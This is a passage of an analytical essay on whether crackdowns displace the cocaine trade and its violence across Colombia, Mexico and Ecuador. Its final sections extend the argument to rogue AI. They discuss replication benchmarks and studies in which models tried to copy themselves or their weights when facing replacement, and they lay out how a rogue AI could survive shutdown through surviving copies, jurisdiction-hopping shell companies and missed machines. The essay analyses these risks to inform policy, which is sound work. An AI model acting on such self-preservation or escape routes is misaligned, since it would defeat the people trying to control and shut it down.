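Colombia eased some kinds of pressure, but not interdiction. With foreign partners, it seized around 900 tons of cocaine in 2025, according to the Quincy Institute, more than four times the 2009 figure. Critics suspect that some seizures were counted twice. Even so, if interdiction caused the 2006–2009 shortage, much more of it should have slowed the boom, and it did not visibly do so. When laboratories produce thousands of tonnes, traffickers can lose hundreds and still have more to sell than before.

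Cocaine production also fell less than coca cultivation before the boom. At its low point in 2013, world production was a little over 900 tonnes, close to what the trade could produce around 1990. Twenty years of pressure may have prevented growth, but they did not shrink the industry much below its size in Escobar's day.

LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026) reports that coca cultivation in Peru declined for a third consecutive year in 2024, while it increased in Colombia and Bolivia. Colombian growers have become so productive that they could be taking business from Peruvians, as cheaper producers do in lawful trades. The shift is therefore not necessarily evidence of a balloon effect, in which a crackdown in one country pushes cultivation into others.

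On balance, the evidence since 2000 suggests that coca growing was only partly displaced from Colombia to other countries. Pressure on Colombia reduced its coca by more than other countries added, and for a few years it made cocaine more expensive in the United States. Growers recovered much of the loss through higher yields, and the reduction in coca did not last after policy changed. Recovery within Colombia was probably a bigger problem for Plan Colombia than displacement to other countries.

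### The return to spraying

Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing politician who became Colombia's president on 7 August 2026, promised to renew the pressure on coca by spraying more than 330,000 hectares. That is more coca than the UN counts in all of Colombia, so the plan may rely on a higher estimate or allow for spraying some fields twice. His predecessor, Gustavo Petro, had already allowed some spraying from low-flying drones.

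Within three weeks, the new government repealed the 2015 resolution against spraying glyphosate from the air, according to CR Hoy's *Colombia elimina prohibición de fumigaciones aéreas con glifosato en cultivos de coca* (2026). It then chose a different weedkiller, glufosinate ammonium, for its first trial. *Colombia announces new aerial fumigation pilot program* (Alsema, 2026) describes an order for the police to spray ten square kilometres of Putumayo, a coca-growing department in the south, from a crewed aircraft. To spray beyond the trial, the government needs approval from the health and environmental authorities, the Constitutional Court and local communities. President Iván Duque, who governed from 2018 to 2022, also promised to bring spraying back but never met the court's conditions.

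A local foundation soon sued over the trial to protect residents' fundamental rights, though it said it did not oppose eradication, and a judge in Puerto Asís suspended the spraying while considering the case (Radio Santa Fe, *Juzgado frena temporalmente plan piloto de fumigación aérea de cultivos ilícitos*, 2026). On 3 November a higher court extended the suspension for up to four months, citing doubts about health and the environment (Mendoza, *Colombia Court Keeps Coca Spraying Paused*, 2026). The plaintiffs had warned that there were no definite reports on the use of the chemical (Semana, *Tribunal ordenó mantener suspendida la aspersión aérea con glufosinato en el Putumayo*, 2026).

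The government is meanwhile seeking approval through the ordinary process. The environmental licensing agency began reviewing the police's impact study on 9 November, according to El Espectador's *Glufosinato de amonio* (2026).

Even if the courts allow the trial, it will cover only 1,000 hectares, about 0.4 percent of Colombia's coca. The police can learn from it whether glufosinate kills the bushes and where the wind carries the spray, but not whether farmers would respond to a national campaign by replanting, moving or getting more from the fields that survive. Those responses determined how much cocaine the last campaign prevented.

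## Did the violence move with the trade?

Colombia had roughly 10,000 fewer homicides in 2008 than in 2000. In Mexico, homicides rose from 8,686 in 2007 to 25,329 in 2010, according to Castillo and colleagues. These figures alone don't establish that violence moved from Colombia to Mexico with the cocaine trade.

Large-scale violence did not begin in Mexico when the cocaine trade moved there. The last Cali leader surrendered in 1996, but *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick 2020) cites a count of only 150 to 275 deaths a year in fights between Mexican trafficking groups from 1996 to 2003. Traffickers had moved large amounts of cocaine through Mexico for more than a decade with little open warfare, so the arrival of the trade cannot by itself explain the later killing.

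In 2006, Colombia turned to seizing finished cocaine, and President Calderón began his offensive against Mexican traffickers. Economists have tried to estimate how much of the violence each change caused.

### Seizures in Colombia and killings in Mexico

Traffickers cannot go to court over a stolen load or a broken agreement, so they use force to defend their business and to take other people's. The more the business is worth, the more they will spend on fighting for it. Castillo and colleagues argue that cocaine seizures can make the business worth more.

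Suppose Mexican groups sell 200 tonnes of cocaine a year at $20,000 a kilo, for $4 billion. Seizures in Colombia then cut their supply to 180 tonnes. If demand is inelastic, the price must rise by more than 10 percent before buyers cut their purchases by a tenth. If it rises by 20 percent, the groups sell 180 tonnes at $24,000 a kilo and take in $4.32 billion, which is $320 million more than before. If a 5 percent rise were enough, they would take in only $3.78 billion and have less to fight over.

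Demand for cocaine is hard to measure, but Castillo and Kronick report that many estimates of its price elasticity lie between –0.9 and –1. At those values, a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by 9 or 10 percent, so revenue would hardly change. However, most of these estimates measure how users respond to street prices. Mexican groups sell wholesale, where prices can rise much further before users notice, so a shortage could still increase their revenue substantially.

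Violence in Mexico rose as Colombia's cocaine supply fell, but both governments had changed policy at about the same time, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that scarcity caused the violence. Castillo and colleagues therefore compared individual months from December 2006 to December 2010. The amount of cocaine Colombian police seize in a month depends partly on tips and luck, and these seizures do not imprison Mexican traffickers or remove local bosses in Mexico. If killings in Mexico rise in months of high Colombian seizures, after allowing for longer trends, scarcity is the likely reason. Seizures inside Mexico would not work for this test because they also weaken particular groups and invite attacks on them.

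The study found that a 1 percent increase in Colombia's monthly seizures raised Mexico's homicide rate by 0.06 to 0.09 percent. In the fifth of municipalities closest to the American border, the rate rose by 0.12 to 0.16 percent. Among municipalities with cartels, violence rose only in those with at least two cartels, and the effect was larger in places that had historically voted for Calderón's National Action Party (PAN).

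The method would fail if something else affected both countries in the same month. American agencies share intelligence with Colombia and Mexico, so a breakthrough against one smuggling network might lead to a large seizure in one country and arrests in the other. Cocaine also takes time to travel, although traffickers who hear of a lost shipment may raise prices or rob a rival before their own stocks run low. The pattern across municipalities makes the result more believable, because a coincidence is unlikely to appear only where cartels had competitors.

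From the monthly results, Castillo and colleagues calculate that the fall in Colombia's cocaine supply between 2006 and 2009 explains 10 to 14 percent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate. That share probably amounted to around a thousand killings a year by 2009. In their 2014 draft, which dealt with northern Mexico, they attributed 21 percent of the increase in homicides and 46 percent of the increase in drug-related homicides to cocaine scarcity.

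The 10 to 14 percent estimate may be too high because it uses the whole fall in net supply, less than a quarter of which came from higher seizures. Based on the monthly estimates, the rise in annual seizures of about 60 percent would have raised the homicide rate by only 3 to 5 percent. A smaller crop also makes cocaine scarcer, but the monthly data do not measure its effect on homicides.

Even if the published estimate is right, Colombia's seizures account for at most 14 percent of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate. They made a bad situation worse, but this is a much weaker claim than that Colombia became more peaceful by moving its violence to Mexico.

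### Towns that narrowly elected a PAN mayor

Calderón sent 6,500 federal troops against the traffickers in his second week as president and had about 45,000 deployed by the end of his term in 2012. To tell whether the troops caused violence or went where it was already rising, researchers need to compare towns that differ in little except whether they had a crackdown.

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, found such towns through mayoral elections. A Mexican mayor appoints the local police chief, and local police know who is passing through. PAN mayors were more likely than others to ask Calderón's government for help, and had career reasons to cooperate with it. Dell compared municipalities where the PAN had barely won with those where it had barely lost. In 152 municipalities, the margin in the 2007 or 2008 election was five percentage points or less. Those the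 PAN won and those it lost were similar in income, population, distance from the border and other characteristics, and had been about equally violent before the vote.

After the new mayors took office, drug-related killings doubled where the PAN had barely lost and rose to 5.5 times their earlier level where it had barely won. The PAN towns had about 33 more such killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants, which is almost as large as Colombia's entire homicide rate in 2008. The difference lasted through the mayors' three-year terms.

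More than 85 percent of the drug-related violence consisted of people in the trade killing one another. Dell thinks that crackdowns weakened whichever group controlled a town and that rivals then tried to take it. Arrests of senior traffickers, though rare, were about twice as common after a narrow PAN victory. The extra killings occurred mainly in towns where a major group bordered a rival's territory. The increase was smaller and less certain where the group's neighbours were allies, and close to zero where there was only a local gang. Killers were also rarely arrested. In Chihuahua, the state that includes Ciudad Juárez, fewer than 4 percent of the homicides of 2010 had led to an arrest by the end of 2011.

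The evidence for other explanations is weaker. A change of party alone does not seem to explain the violence, since close elections between the other two large parties had no comparable effect. Official data on corrupt mayors show little difference between the PAN and its opponents, although corruption is hard to observe.

Dell estimates that crackdowns caused at least half of the national rise in homicides. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The PAN governed about a third of municipalities. If all towns had started out equally violent, and every PAN town had followed the pattern of those the party narrowly won, the extra killings in PAN towns would make up 54 percent of the total increase. Dell considers half a lower limit because federal forces also went to towns with other mayors. But towns with close elections may not be typical. When Dell included every election with a PAN candidate,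 the effect on drug-related killings was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The estimate of "at least half" is therefore much less certain than the difference between towns the PAN narrowly won and those it narrowly lost.

This share should not be added to the 10 to 14 percent for scarcity, because the two causes reinforce each other. A shortage causes the most violence where a crackdown has already unsettled the local groups. Other suggested causes, such as easier access to guns and the traffickers' move into extortion, may explain some of the rest, but nobody has a reliable figure for them.

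### Whether the drugs took another road

Dell also tested whether crackdowns moved the traffic, using a model in which traffickers take the shortest route along Mexico's roads from the places that produce drugs to the American border or a major port. When a PAN mayor took office after a close election, Dell treated that town as closed and calculated a new shortest route, which passed through other towns, possibly far away.

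The value of drugs seized in a town rose by about 18 percent when it acquired a predicted route. Police there might have become more active, so Dell also checked seizures of cocaine, which usually enters Mexico on the Pacific coast and travels by different roads. Those did not change in the same towns. The drugs that moved were marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine made in Mexico. This is good evidence of displacement within the country, but not direct evidence about cocaine. The result is also weaker when the sample includes the elections of 2009 and 2010.

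Some violence followed the traffic. In towns that acquired a route, the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. But Dell calculates that the crackdowns' direct effect on violence was about thirty times as large as this spillover. The model misses some of the routes traffickers used, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, most of the extra killing happened in the towns the government had targeted.

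Dell could not calculate a displacement ratio, because nobody knew how much had travelled along each road or what share the police were catching.

In Brazil, violence did follow a trafficking route. VoxDev's *Cocaine*, a page of research summaries, describes evidence that air interdiction from 2004 pushed smugglers onto the rivers of the Amazon and increased violence in towns there.

### How a truce between traffickers breaks down

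Castillo and Kronick built a mathematical model to explain why traffickers sometimes share a market and sometimes fight over it. Groups in the model spend money on gunmen, and each gets a share of the smuggling routes equal to its share of the total spending. If none of them spends anything, they split the routes equally.

Consider two groups and a trade worth $100 million a year before the cost of fighting:

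| What happens | Income from routes | Cost of fighting | What the group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| One attacks a peaceful rival | Almost $100 million | Very little | Almost $100 million, for one year |
| Both fight | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

An attack doubles a leader's income from $50 million to $100 million for one year, after which the rival arms itself and each side keeps $25 million a year. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how much the leader values later income. A leader who values a dollar next year at 80 cents today would value permanent peace at $250 million and an attack at $200 million, and so keeps the peace. If the government starts hunting leaders, and the risk of prison or death lowers the value of next year's dollar to 50 cents, peace is worth $100 million and an attack $125 million. The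 two options are worth the same when next year's dollar is valued at about 67 cents.

If seizures raise the value of the trade to $120 million, every figure in the table rises by a fifth, so a patient leader still has no reason to attack. But groups already fighting will spend $30 million each instead of $25 million. In the model, seizures therefore increase violence only once peace has broken down.

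Castillo and Kronick found this pattern in Mexico. Before 2006, monthly seizures in Colombia had no visible effect on violence in Mexico. They suggest that Calderón's pursuit of cartel leaders made the survivors too short-sighted to keep agreements, and that profits then began to affect violence.

Political changes may also have contributed to the violence. The PRI had been losing control of states and towns, and Castillo and Kronick cite research that attributes the war between cartels to these local changes of power, because incoming governors no longer enforced the old arrangements with traffickers. The model also leaves out fights over who succeeds an arrested leader. It keeps the number of groups fixed, but Dell reports that the number of major Mexican organisations rose from 6 in 2007 to 16 in 2011. By the same formula, leaders must value next year's dollar at 86 cents or more for peace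 to hold among six groups, and at 94 cents or more among sixteen. If removing leaders also splits their organisations, it does more damage than the model allows for.

### Mexico's campaign since 2006

Mexico was already removing cartel leaders when Robert Bonner urged it in 2010 to copy Colombia's kingpin strategy. Mexican marines had killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva, a former ally of the Sinaloa cartel, in December 2009. Mexico captured Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, Sinaloa's best-known leader, in 2014 and again in 2016 after an escape, and extradited him in 2017. In 2024 American agents arrested Ismael Zambada, who had helped lead Sinaloa for decades, after one of Guzmán's sons delivered him to the United States. Followers of the Guzmán and Zambada families then went to war with each other.

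The latest phase began on 22 February 2026, when the army said that Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, had died. Mexico has since arrested several of the group's commanders, according to *Mexico Keeps Arresting Cartel Commanders* (Cruz, 2026). In *Six months without El Mencho in Mexico*, Ferri (2026) describes his death as the start of an offensive against a group that had operated for years with relative impunity, and thinks the later captures raise doubts about whether it can reorganise.

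Officials and reporters do not agree on who now runs the group. In June Mexico's security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, warned that it had kept its regional leaders (Corona 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). The American government named Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader in July, but *US Names El Mencho's Successor* (Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann 2026) suggests that the group may have other plans.

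In November Mexican forces captured another trafficker, Meza Flores, who was on the FBI's ten most wanted list. Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11* describes a firefight and widespread chaos. PBS News' *Mexico’s most powerful cartels adapt* (2026) describes the arrest as part of a crackdown that Mexico is intensifying under pressure from President Trump and with American intelligence support.

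Mexico now seems to be going after the Jalisco group's lieutenants as well as its boss, as Bonner advised. If it succeeds, Bonner could be right that the group would fall apart, as Cali did, and Castillo and Kronick could be right that neighbouring groups would fight over what it leaves behind. Colombia destroyed its two dominant organisations one after the other, but Mexico has many more groups ready to take over a rival's territory, so the same strategy is likely to lead to more deaths there.

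### Ecuador and the ports

*Cocaine goes bananas* (Daniele, Soliman and Vargas, 2026) estimates that Colombia's surge in cocaine production after 2013 raised homicide rates by 41 percent in the country's port areas and by 26 percent in municipalities that produced cocaine. The surge might have been expected to lower violence if shortages, such as that of 2006–2009, raise it by making cocaine more valuable.

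Violence also spread to Ecuador, which produces almost no cocaine but exports bananas worldwide. Traffickers like to hide cocaine in banana shipments because ports cannot delay fruit for long. Daniele and colleagues say that the surge in Colombian cocaine contributed to a nearly fivefold increase in Ecuador's homicide rate, though they do not attribute the whole increase to it. Crisis Group (2025), an organisation that studies armed conflict, reports in *Curbing Violence in Latin America's Drug Trafficking Hotspots* that Ecuador was South America's most violent country in 2024.

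Cocaine traffic through Ecuador has clearly grown, though it is unclear by how much. According to RUSI's *The Colombia–Ecuador Organised Crime and Security Nexus*, cocaine seizures at Ecuador's ports grew from 6 tonnes in 2019 to 295 tonnes in 2024, partly because the authorities became better at finding the drug. About 30 percent of the cocaine that customs services detected in shipping containers worldwide in 2023 and 2024 had left an Ecuadorian port.

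But much cocaine was leaving through Ecuador before the violence rose sharply. The Spectator reports that up to a third of Colombia's cocaine was passing through the port of Guayaquil by 2019. Mexican traffickers had moved into the Colombian trade after the FARC disbanded, and hired Ecuadorian gangs to handle shipping. Yet IACSP Magazine describes violence before 2020 as low. In December 2020 gunmen killed the boss of Los Choneros, the country's largest gang, in a shopping mall. His organisation split, and the fight over the ports intensified.

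Ecuador's experience resembles Mexico's, where heavy trafficking coexisted with relative peace until something disrupted the groups that controlled it. In Ecuador, the disruption was a murder by criminals rather than a government campaign. One killing cannot explain all the violence, since the country's prisons and ports were also badly run, but it fits the view that competition for a route causes more violence than the trafficking itself.

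Some of Ecuador's violence was probably displaced from Colombia, but most of it is better described as expansion, like the spread of Mexican groups into Central America. Phenomenal World (2024) argues that Plan Colombia pushed coca towards the country's borders, where new smuggling networks grew up. In a radio interview (RUSI, *BBC 5 Live*, 2026), an analyst said that weak institutions had left Ecuador open to "this displacement of routes from Colombia". But homicides rose in Colombia's own ports at the same time, so the violence did not simply move from Colombia to Ecuador.

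The boom reached Europe too. Daniele and colleagues found that in countries with strong trade links to Colombia and Ecuador, retail cocaine prices fell, consumption in port cities rose by 60 percent, and violent crime in port provinces rose by 7 percent. That rise in violence is serious, but it is far smaller than Guayaquil's, even though Europe's ports handle much of the same cocaine. A likely reason is that gangs that start a war in a European port can expect the police to solve many of the murders.

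### Why shortage and plenty can both be deadly

These findings can both be true because people fight over particular places, and a port can become more valuable even as the whole market becomes less valuable.

Suppose gangs in a port earn $1,000 for every kilo they get onto a ship. At 50 tonnes a year, the business is worth $50 million. If a glut then pushes the fee down to $700 but brings 300 tonnes, control of the port is worth $210 million, because the quantity rises far more than the price falls. In northern Mexico during the shortage, the quantity fell, but each remaining kilo was worth much more to the groups that owned it. In both cases there was more to gain from driving out a rival.

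The extra money does not always lead to fighting. A single group with secure control has no rival to fight, which is why the effect in Mexico appeared only where several cartels operated and why Medellín was fairly quiet under Don Berna. Patient rivals can also share a route. The risk of violence is greatest when a route suddenly becomes more valuable and nobody has secure control of it.

Crisis Group adds that violence has become a permanent feature of how the trade works. Financiers and international traffickers contract out each stage of the journey and stay out of sight, while local gangs compete to be hired. The larger groups often pay these gangs in drugs, which they sell on the street, and weapons, which they use to extort their neighbours. If this is right, peace among those at the top of the trade will do little for residents of places such as Durán, near Guayaquil, or Buenaventura,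 on Colombia's Pacific coast. The small firms that replaced Cali, though no threat to the Colombian state, may also do more harm to the people living near them than Cali did.

### Policies that could reduce the killing

The research does not show whether governments should, in general, seize more cocaine. Successful seizures may increase killings further along the route, but letting production grow has not brought peace either. Castillo and colleagues favour measures that reduce traffickers' revenue. Reducing demand, for example by treating heavy users, would do that most reliably because it lowers both the price and the quantity sold.

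Castillo and Kronick want the state to reward traffickers for keeping the peace. Cracking down on everyone when violence rises can backfire, because a group that breaks a truce may profit from the higher prices that result. They propose that police instead focus on the group that broke the truce, seizing its shipments and pursuing its leaders, while keeping ordinary pressure on the others. They calculate that this would reduce violence under almost any plausible estimate of demand. They cite Rio de Janeiro, where a policing programme that aimed to retake territory from armed gangs, rather than end drug dealing, reduced fighting in contested areas.

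Colombia followed a similar policy when it went after Escobar first, but its police ended up in contact with Los Pepes. Targeting the most violent group requires police who can find out which group attacked first and who aren't working for its rivals. Where the police are corrupt, a trafficker could stage an attack that is blamed on a competitor and let the state destroy that competitor.

Dell's simpler recommendation is to give enforcing the laws against murder priority over stopping drugs. In 2010 the state of Yucatán made arrests for all 34 of its homicides, while Chihuahua made almost no arrests for its own. The comparison does not prove that arrests kept Yucatán peaceful, because 34 murders are much easier to solve than thousands. But prosecuting murderers does not raise the price of cocaine, and it makes attacking a weakened rival more dangerous.

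Crisis Group also recommends better protecting police and prisons from corruption, controlling guns, creating legal work for young people in gang areas and, in some cases, talking with the gangs. Several of these measures take years, but a smuggling route can shift within months. Governments planning a large crackdown would do well to strengthen the police and courts in the most likely transit countries before it starts, preparation that Ecuador largely lacked.

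## The argument that suppressed rogue AI would reappear elsewhere

After Colombia broke up the Medellín and Cali organisations, the American buyers, the profits and the thinly policed territory that had supported them remained, and other traffickers soon made use of all three. The argument that rogue AI would return after a takedown has the same form. If one country or computing company removed an AI system running outside anyone's control, the conditions that had kept it going would still exist, and something else could use them. The argument rests on laboratory tests, legal reasoning and comparisons with ordinary crime, not on any recorded case of a rogue AI coming back after it was shut down.

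### What a rogue AI needs

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and it does nothing until a computer runs them. A rogue AI therefore needs computers, money to rent them or a way to steal their use, and hosts that fail to notice it or choose not to remove it. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute built a set of tests, RepliBench, around a similar list. A system that spreads by itself has to obtain resources, get its weights out of its developer's hands, start copies on other computers and stay on those computers for a long time. In 2025 they tested five leading models, which managed many of the steps but were not yet a credible threat. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) showed that AI models can now copy themselves to other computers without human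 help.

An open-weight model does not have to escape from its developer, because anyone can already download its weights and run it on their own machines.

Suppose a rogue AI rents computers with the proceeds of online fraud, and the rental company closes its accounts. This removes the AI from the company's machines but changes very little about the niche the AI occupied. The people it was cheating are no harder to cheat than before, other companies still rent computers to customers they have never met, and a copy of the weights may be stored elsewhere.

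A rogue AI might survive in that niche on an income too small to interest a criminal. Traffickers want a large profit because they risk prison or death, whereas a rogue AI only has to cover its running costs, and on stolen computers somebody else pays those. But cocaine had millions of users who looked for a new dealer when the police arrested the old one, and their money paid for much of the trade's rebuilding. Nobody would look for a replacement for a rogue AI unless it had been selling them something.

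### Three ways of coming back

The same system could survive as copies that the takedown missed. Escobar's smuggling methods outlived him because other people had learned them, but those people had their own abilities and aims, while a copied AI would have those of the original. A takedown would also have to be extremely thorough. If a system doubles its number of copies every week and the authorities remove 99 percent of them, it regains its old size in under seven weeks. Removing 99.9 percent adds only about three weeks. The doubling time matters far more than the last fraction of a percent, since a system that doubled every six months would need over three years to recover from a 99 percent loss. Growth could also slow after a takedown if the owners of vulnerable machines secured them in response.

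If one rogue AI were suppressed, a different one could take over the resources it had been using. The cartel history is the best evidence for this, because the Mexican groups were successors to the Colombians, not copies of them. But Mexico already had experienced smugglers when the Colombians needed a new route, and removing one rogue AI can only help another if another exists. The two must also have been competing for something scarce. Removing the first from a set of hacked machines might make room for the second. If there were plenty of computers for both, the second would have grown anyway, which would be expansion rather than displacement, much as Peter Reuter argued about Mexican traffickers in Central America.

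Finally, people who were using an AI for their own purposes could switch to another model or platform. This is not rogue AI, because a person is in control. It belongs in the discussion because it is much easier to observe than the other two cases, and so is the most likely to be mistaken for evidence about them.

### LoPucki on software that changes jurisdiction

A legal version of the argument predates today's AI agents. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) asked what would happen if a computer program alone controlled a company. Another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had described a way to arrange this under American law, in which someone sets up two companies under a program's control, makes each the owner of the other, and withdraws from both. LoPucki questioned parts of Bayern's reading of the statutes but accepted that this method could work.

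A company would give the program a legal identity. Without one, a program could collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it could not easily use the money to lease property, open a bank account or contract with legitimate businesses. LoPucki expected companies run by programs to do best in crime, where having nobody for the police to imprison would be a great advantage.

They could also escape a court more easily than people can. A human owner would have to move abroad, but a program could register a new company in another jurisdiction, copy itself there and dissolve the old company. Registration takes as little as an hour in some places and costs as little as seventy dollars in others. If the program had copies in three jurisdictions, a court could revoke one company's charter and seize another's assets without affecting the third.

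LoPucki also gives the example of ten jurisdictions that are each considering a ban on such companies, each with a 90 percent chance of adopting it. If a program has a copy in all ten, on average one copy will survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction rejects the ban is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But governments often copy one another, and if all ten were certain to make the same choice, the chance would be only 10 percent. An agreement among governments would therefore do more harm to the program than ten separate decisions.

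European law already lets human owners do something similar. The EU's highest court ruled that a business could register in the United Kingdom, do no business there and do all its trade in Denmark, avoiding Denmark's stricter rules on setting up a company. LoPucki fears that governments competing to register companies would have little interest in checking whether a human controlled those companies.

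Bayern saw few drawbacks to such companies, because a program with one willing human helper could already do nearly everything they allow. LoPucki answered that a human accomplice has scruples, fears prison and cannot be copied. This is a good answer, but both professors were concerned mainly with legal status, and registering a company abroad does not move the computers on which its program runs. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize whatever assets and operations remain on its territory, and that governments might succeed in policing the programs directly. He assumes that they would fail, because judging the matter would require a technical analysis outside his article's scope, but whether they would fail is most of what is in dispute about rogue AI.

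### Rogue replication and the authority to stop it

The current debate began in 2024, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described rogue replication as a distinct threat. Air and colleagues say METR meant AI systems that act on their own over many steps, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They add that such a system could not be contained at a single point, because someone would have to disable every copy.

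AI companies have since put less weight on a model's ability to replicate itself in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it from that list. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release. Other rules may still delay the release of a dangerous model.

A system that can copy itself will not necessarily try. Air and colleagues cite tests in which more than half of the models attempted to replicate when they had the means and were under pressure from their task. In other tests they cite, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told they would be replaced. Researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but give little indication of how often it would.

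Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. In their scenario, one or a few agents learn to copy themselves, secure computing power and avoid shutdown, and grow into a population that outlives its original task. An organisation might believe it had switched off all its agents while some kept running unsupervised. According to the framework, once this has happened on the open internet, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere.

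A host can keep out an agent it has already removed only if it recognises the agent when it returns, and many agents have no verifiable identity. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could link more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted a service that many others depended on.

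The lack of a single authority over AI is a weaker obstacle to suppressing it than it may seem. Nobody has worldwide authority over cocaine either, and Colombia and the United States still destroyed the organisations they went after. Many governments and companies can each shut down what runs on their own territory or machines. But none of them can alone make sure that the others act too, and a rogue AI could keep running if only a few did not.

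### Police closures of attack-for-hire sites

The closest cases that researchers have measured are police shutdowns of online criminal services. These services were run by people and did not depend on AI, but like a rogue AI, they need computers and an income, can move quickly between countries, and can be restored from backups.

The best-studied are "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, in which a flood of traffic knocks a website or a home internet connection offline. Unlimited use costs around $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to beat an opponent in an online game or disrupt a school exam. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then working. In May 2023 it seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which it had closed in December.

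Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) helped the police choose the targets, then reported what happened in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Of the 48 services, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most had changed only the ending of their web address. All 11 services in the second round returned, typically in about two days. Operators also seemed to be getting faster at putting a new site online after registering its address, though there were too few cases to test this properly. Michael Kenney would have predicted such an improvement from what he saw among the traffickers.

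The reopened sites from the first round attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones had. Yet the number of attacks worldwide, which had dropped by 20 to 40 percent, returned to normal within about six weeks. The two biggest booters had survived both rounds but did not grow much faster than before. Much of the recovery seems to have come from small new services, none of which won a large share of the market, although some customers may have turned to other kinds of attack.

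Something similar happened in Colombia after the Cali arrests, when hundreds of small exporters replaced a few large ones. The old booter services returned within days but were much smaller, and mostly their successors restored the total. Some operators who quit may have helped their successors, since at least one offered its booter's source code for sale.

A 20 to 40 percent fall lasting six weeks adds up to between one and two and a half weeks' worth of attacks. Even that may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

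An earlier operation had a similar result. In December 2018 the FBI seized fifteen booter addresses, and researchers saw one of the closed services reappear at an address its owner had registered in advance and kept unused. According to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), the new address was among the internet's million most popular within three days. Booters often bounce traffic off other people's badly configured machines, and the seizures left those machines online for anyone to use. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be a takedown that deleted its copies but left the security holes it had entered through.

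### Where the customers went

When police seized AlphaBay, an online market for drugs and other illegal goods, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring its server. Vu and colleagues mention the case only as background and don't measure how much of the trade moved or how long the damage lasted. But the case shows that if police know where displaced users are likely to go, they can start monitoring that site before the users arrive.

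Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a version of this with booters. Before the 2022 seizures, it set up fake attack sites that let visitors register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. On their busiest day the fake sites had 1,234 visits, about a third as many as the seized and reopened sites together. Within about a week, the fake sites had almost no visitors.

About three-quarters of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized site tried only one, which suggests that most users knew of a single booter and had no obvious alternative. Operators knew more about their options. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where companies cooperated with the FBI, fell from 88 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the second. The second round included only 13 addresses, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with operators moving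 out of American reach.

Software did not always adapt even that far. Months after the first seizures, one customer's program was still sending hundreds of attack requests a day to a service that police had taken over. Unlike ordinary automation, the rogue AI that METR described would notice the takeover and look for another service, so the booter figures may understate how well it would recover.

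### Which police actions lasted

Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared several kinds of police action between 2014 and 2019 in *Booting the Booters*. They counted attacks by recording booters' attempts to use decoy machines, then looked for periods when the number fell below the level expected from the season and the long-term trend. The last two rows of this table show later results from Vu and colleagues.

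| Action | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section | October 2016 | –30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the vDOS booter | December 2017 | –24% | 3 weeks |
| British police buy warning adverts | December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stops in the UK | Until soon after the adverts ended |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter | April 2018 | –21% | 3 weeks |
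| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software; other actions | October 2018 | –40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses and arrests three operators | December 2018 | –32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI and partners seize 48 booters | December 2022 | –20% to –40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| FBI and partners seize 11 booters | May 2023 | No clear change | – |

The longest fall in attacks came from closing a place where buyers and sellers met. HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, shut its booter section and banned booter advertisements after a phone call from the FBI. A replacement forum gained almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and later ones under the same name failed to catch on. Sellers scattered to separate chat channels, and no new central meeting place emerged. The closure made it harder for every booter to find customers, unlike the seizure of a single booter.

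Payments were another shared weakness. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the services switched to bitcoin, but only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched too, according to a study cited by Collier and colleagues. vDOS probably still remained profitable until police arrested the men who ran it.

The NCA's adverts, which cost only a few thousand pounds, warned people in Britain who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing, while those on American targets rose faster than before. The comparison makes this one of the more convincing results, because the two countries' users share much of the same online culture and had followed a similar trend.

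Some of the other results are less certain. Collier and colleagues first found dips in attacks and then looked for events in the news that matched them. With so many arrests and court cases, a few matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries help rule this out. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, but there was no clear fall in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, presumably in revenge.

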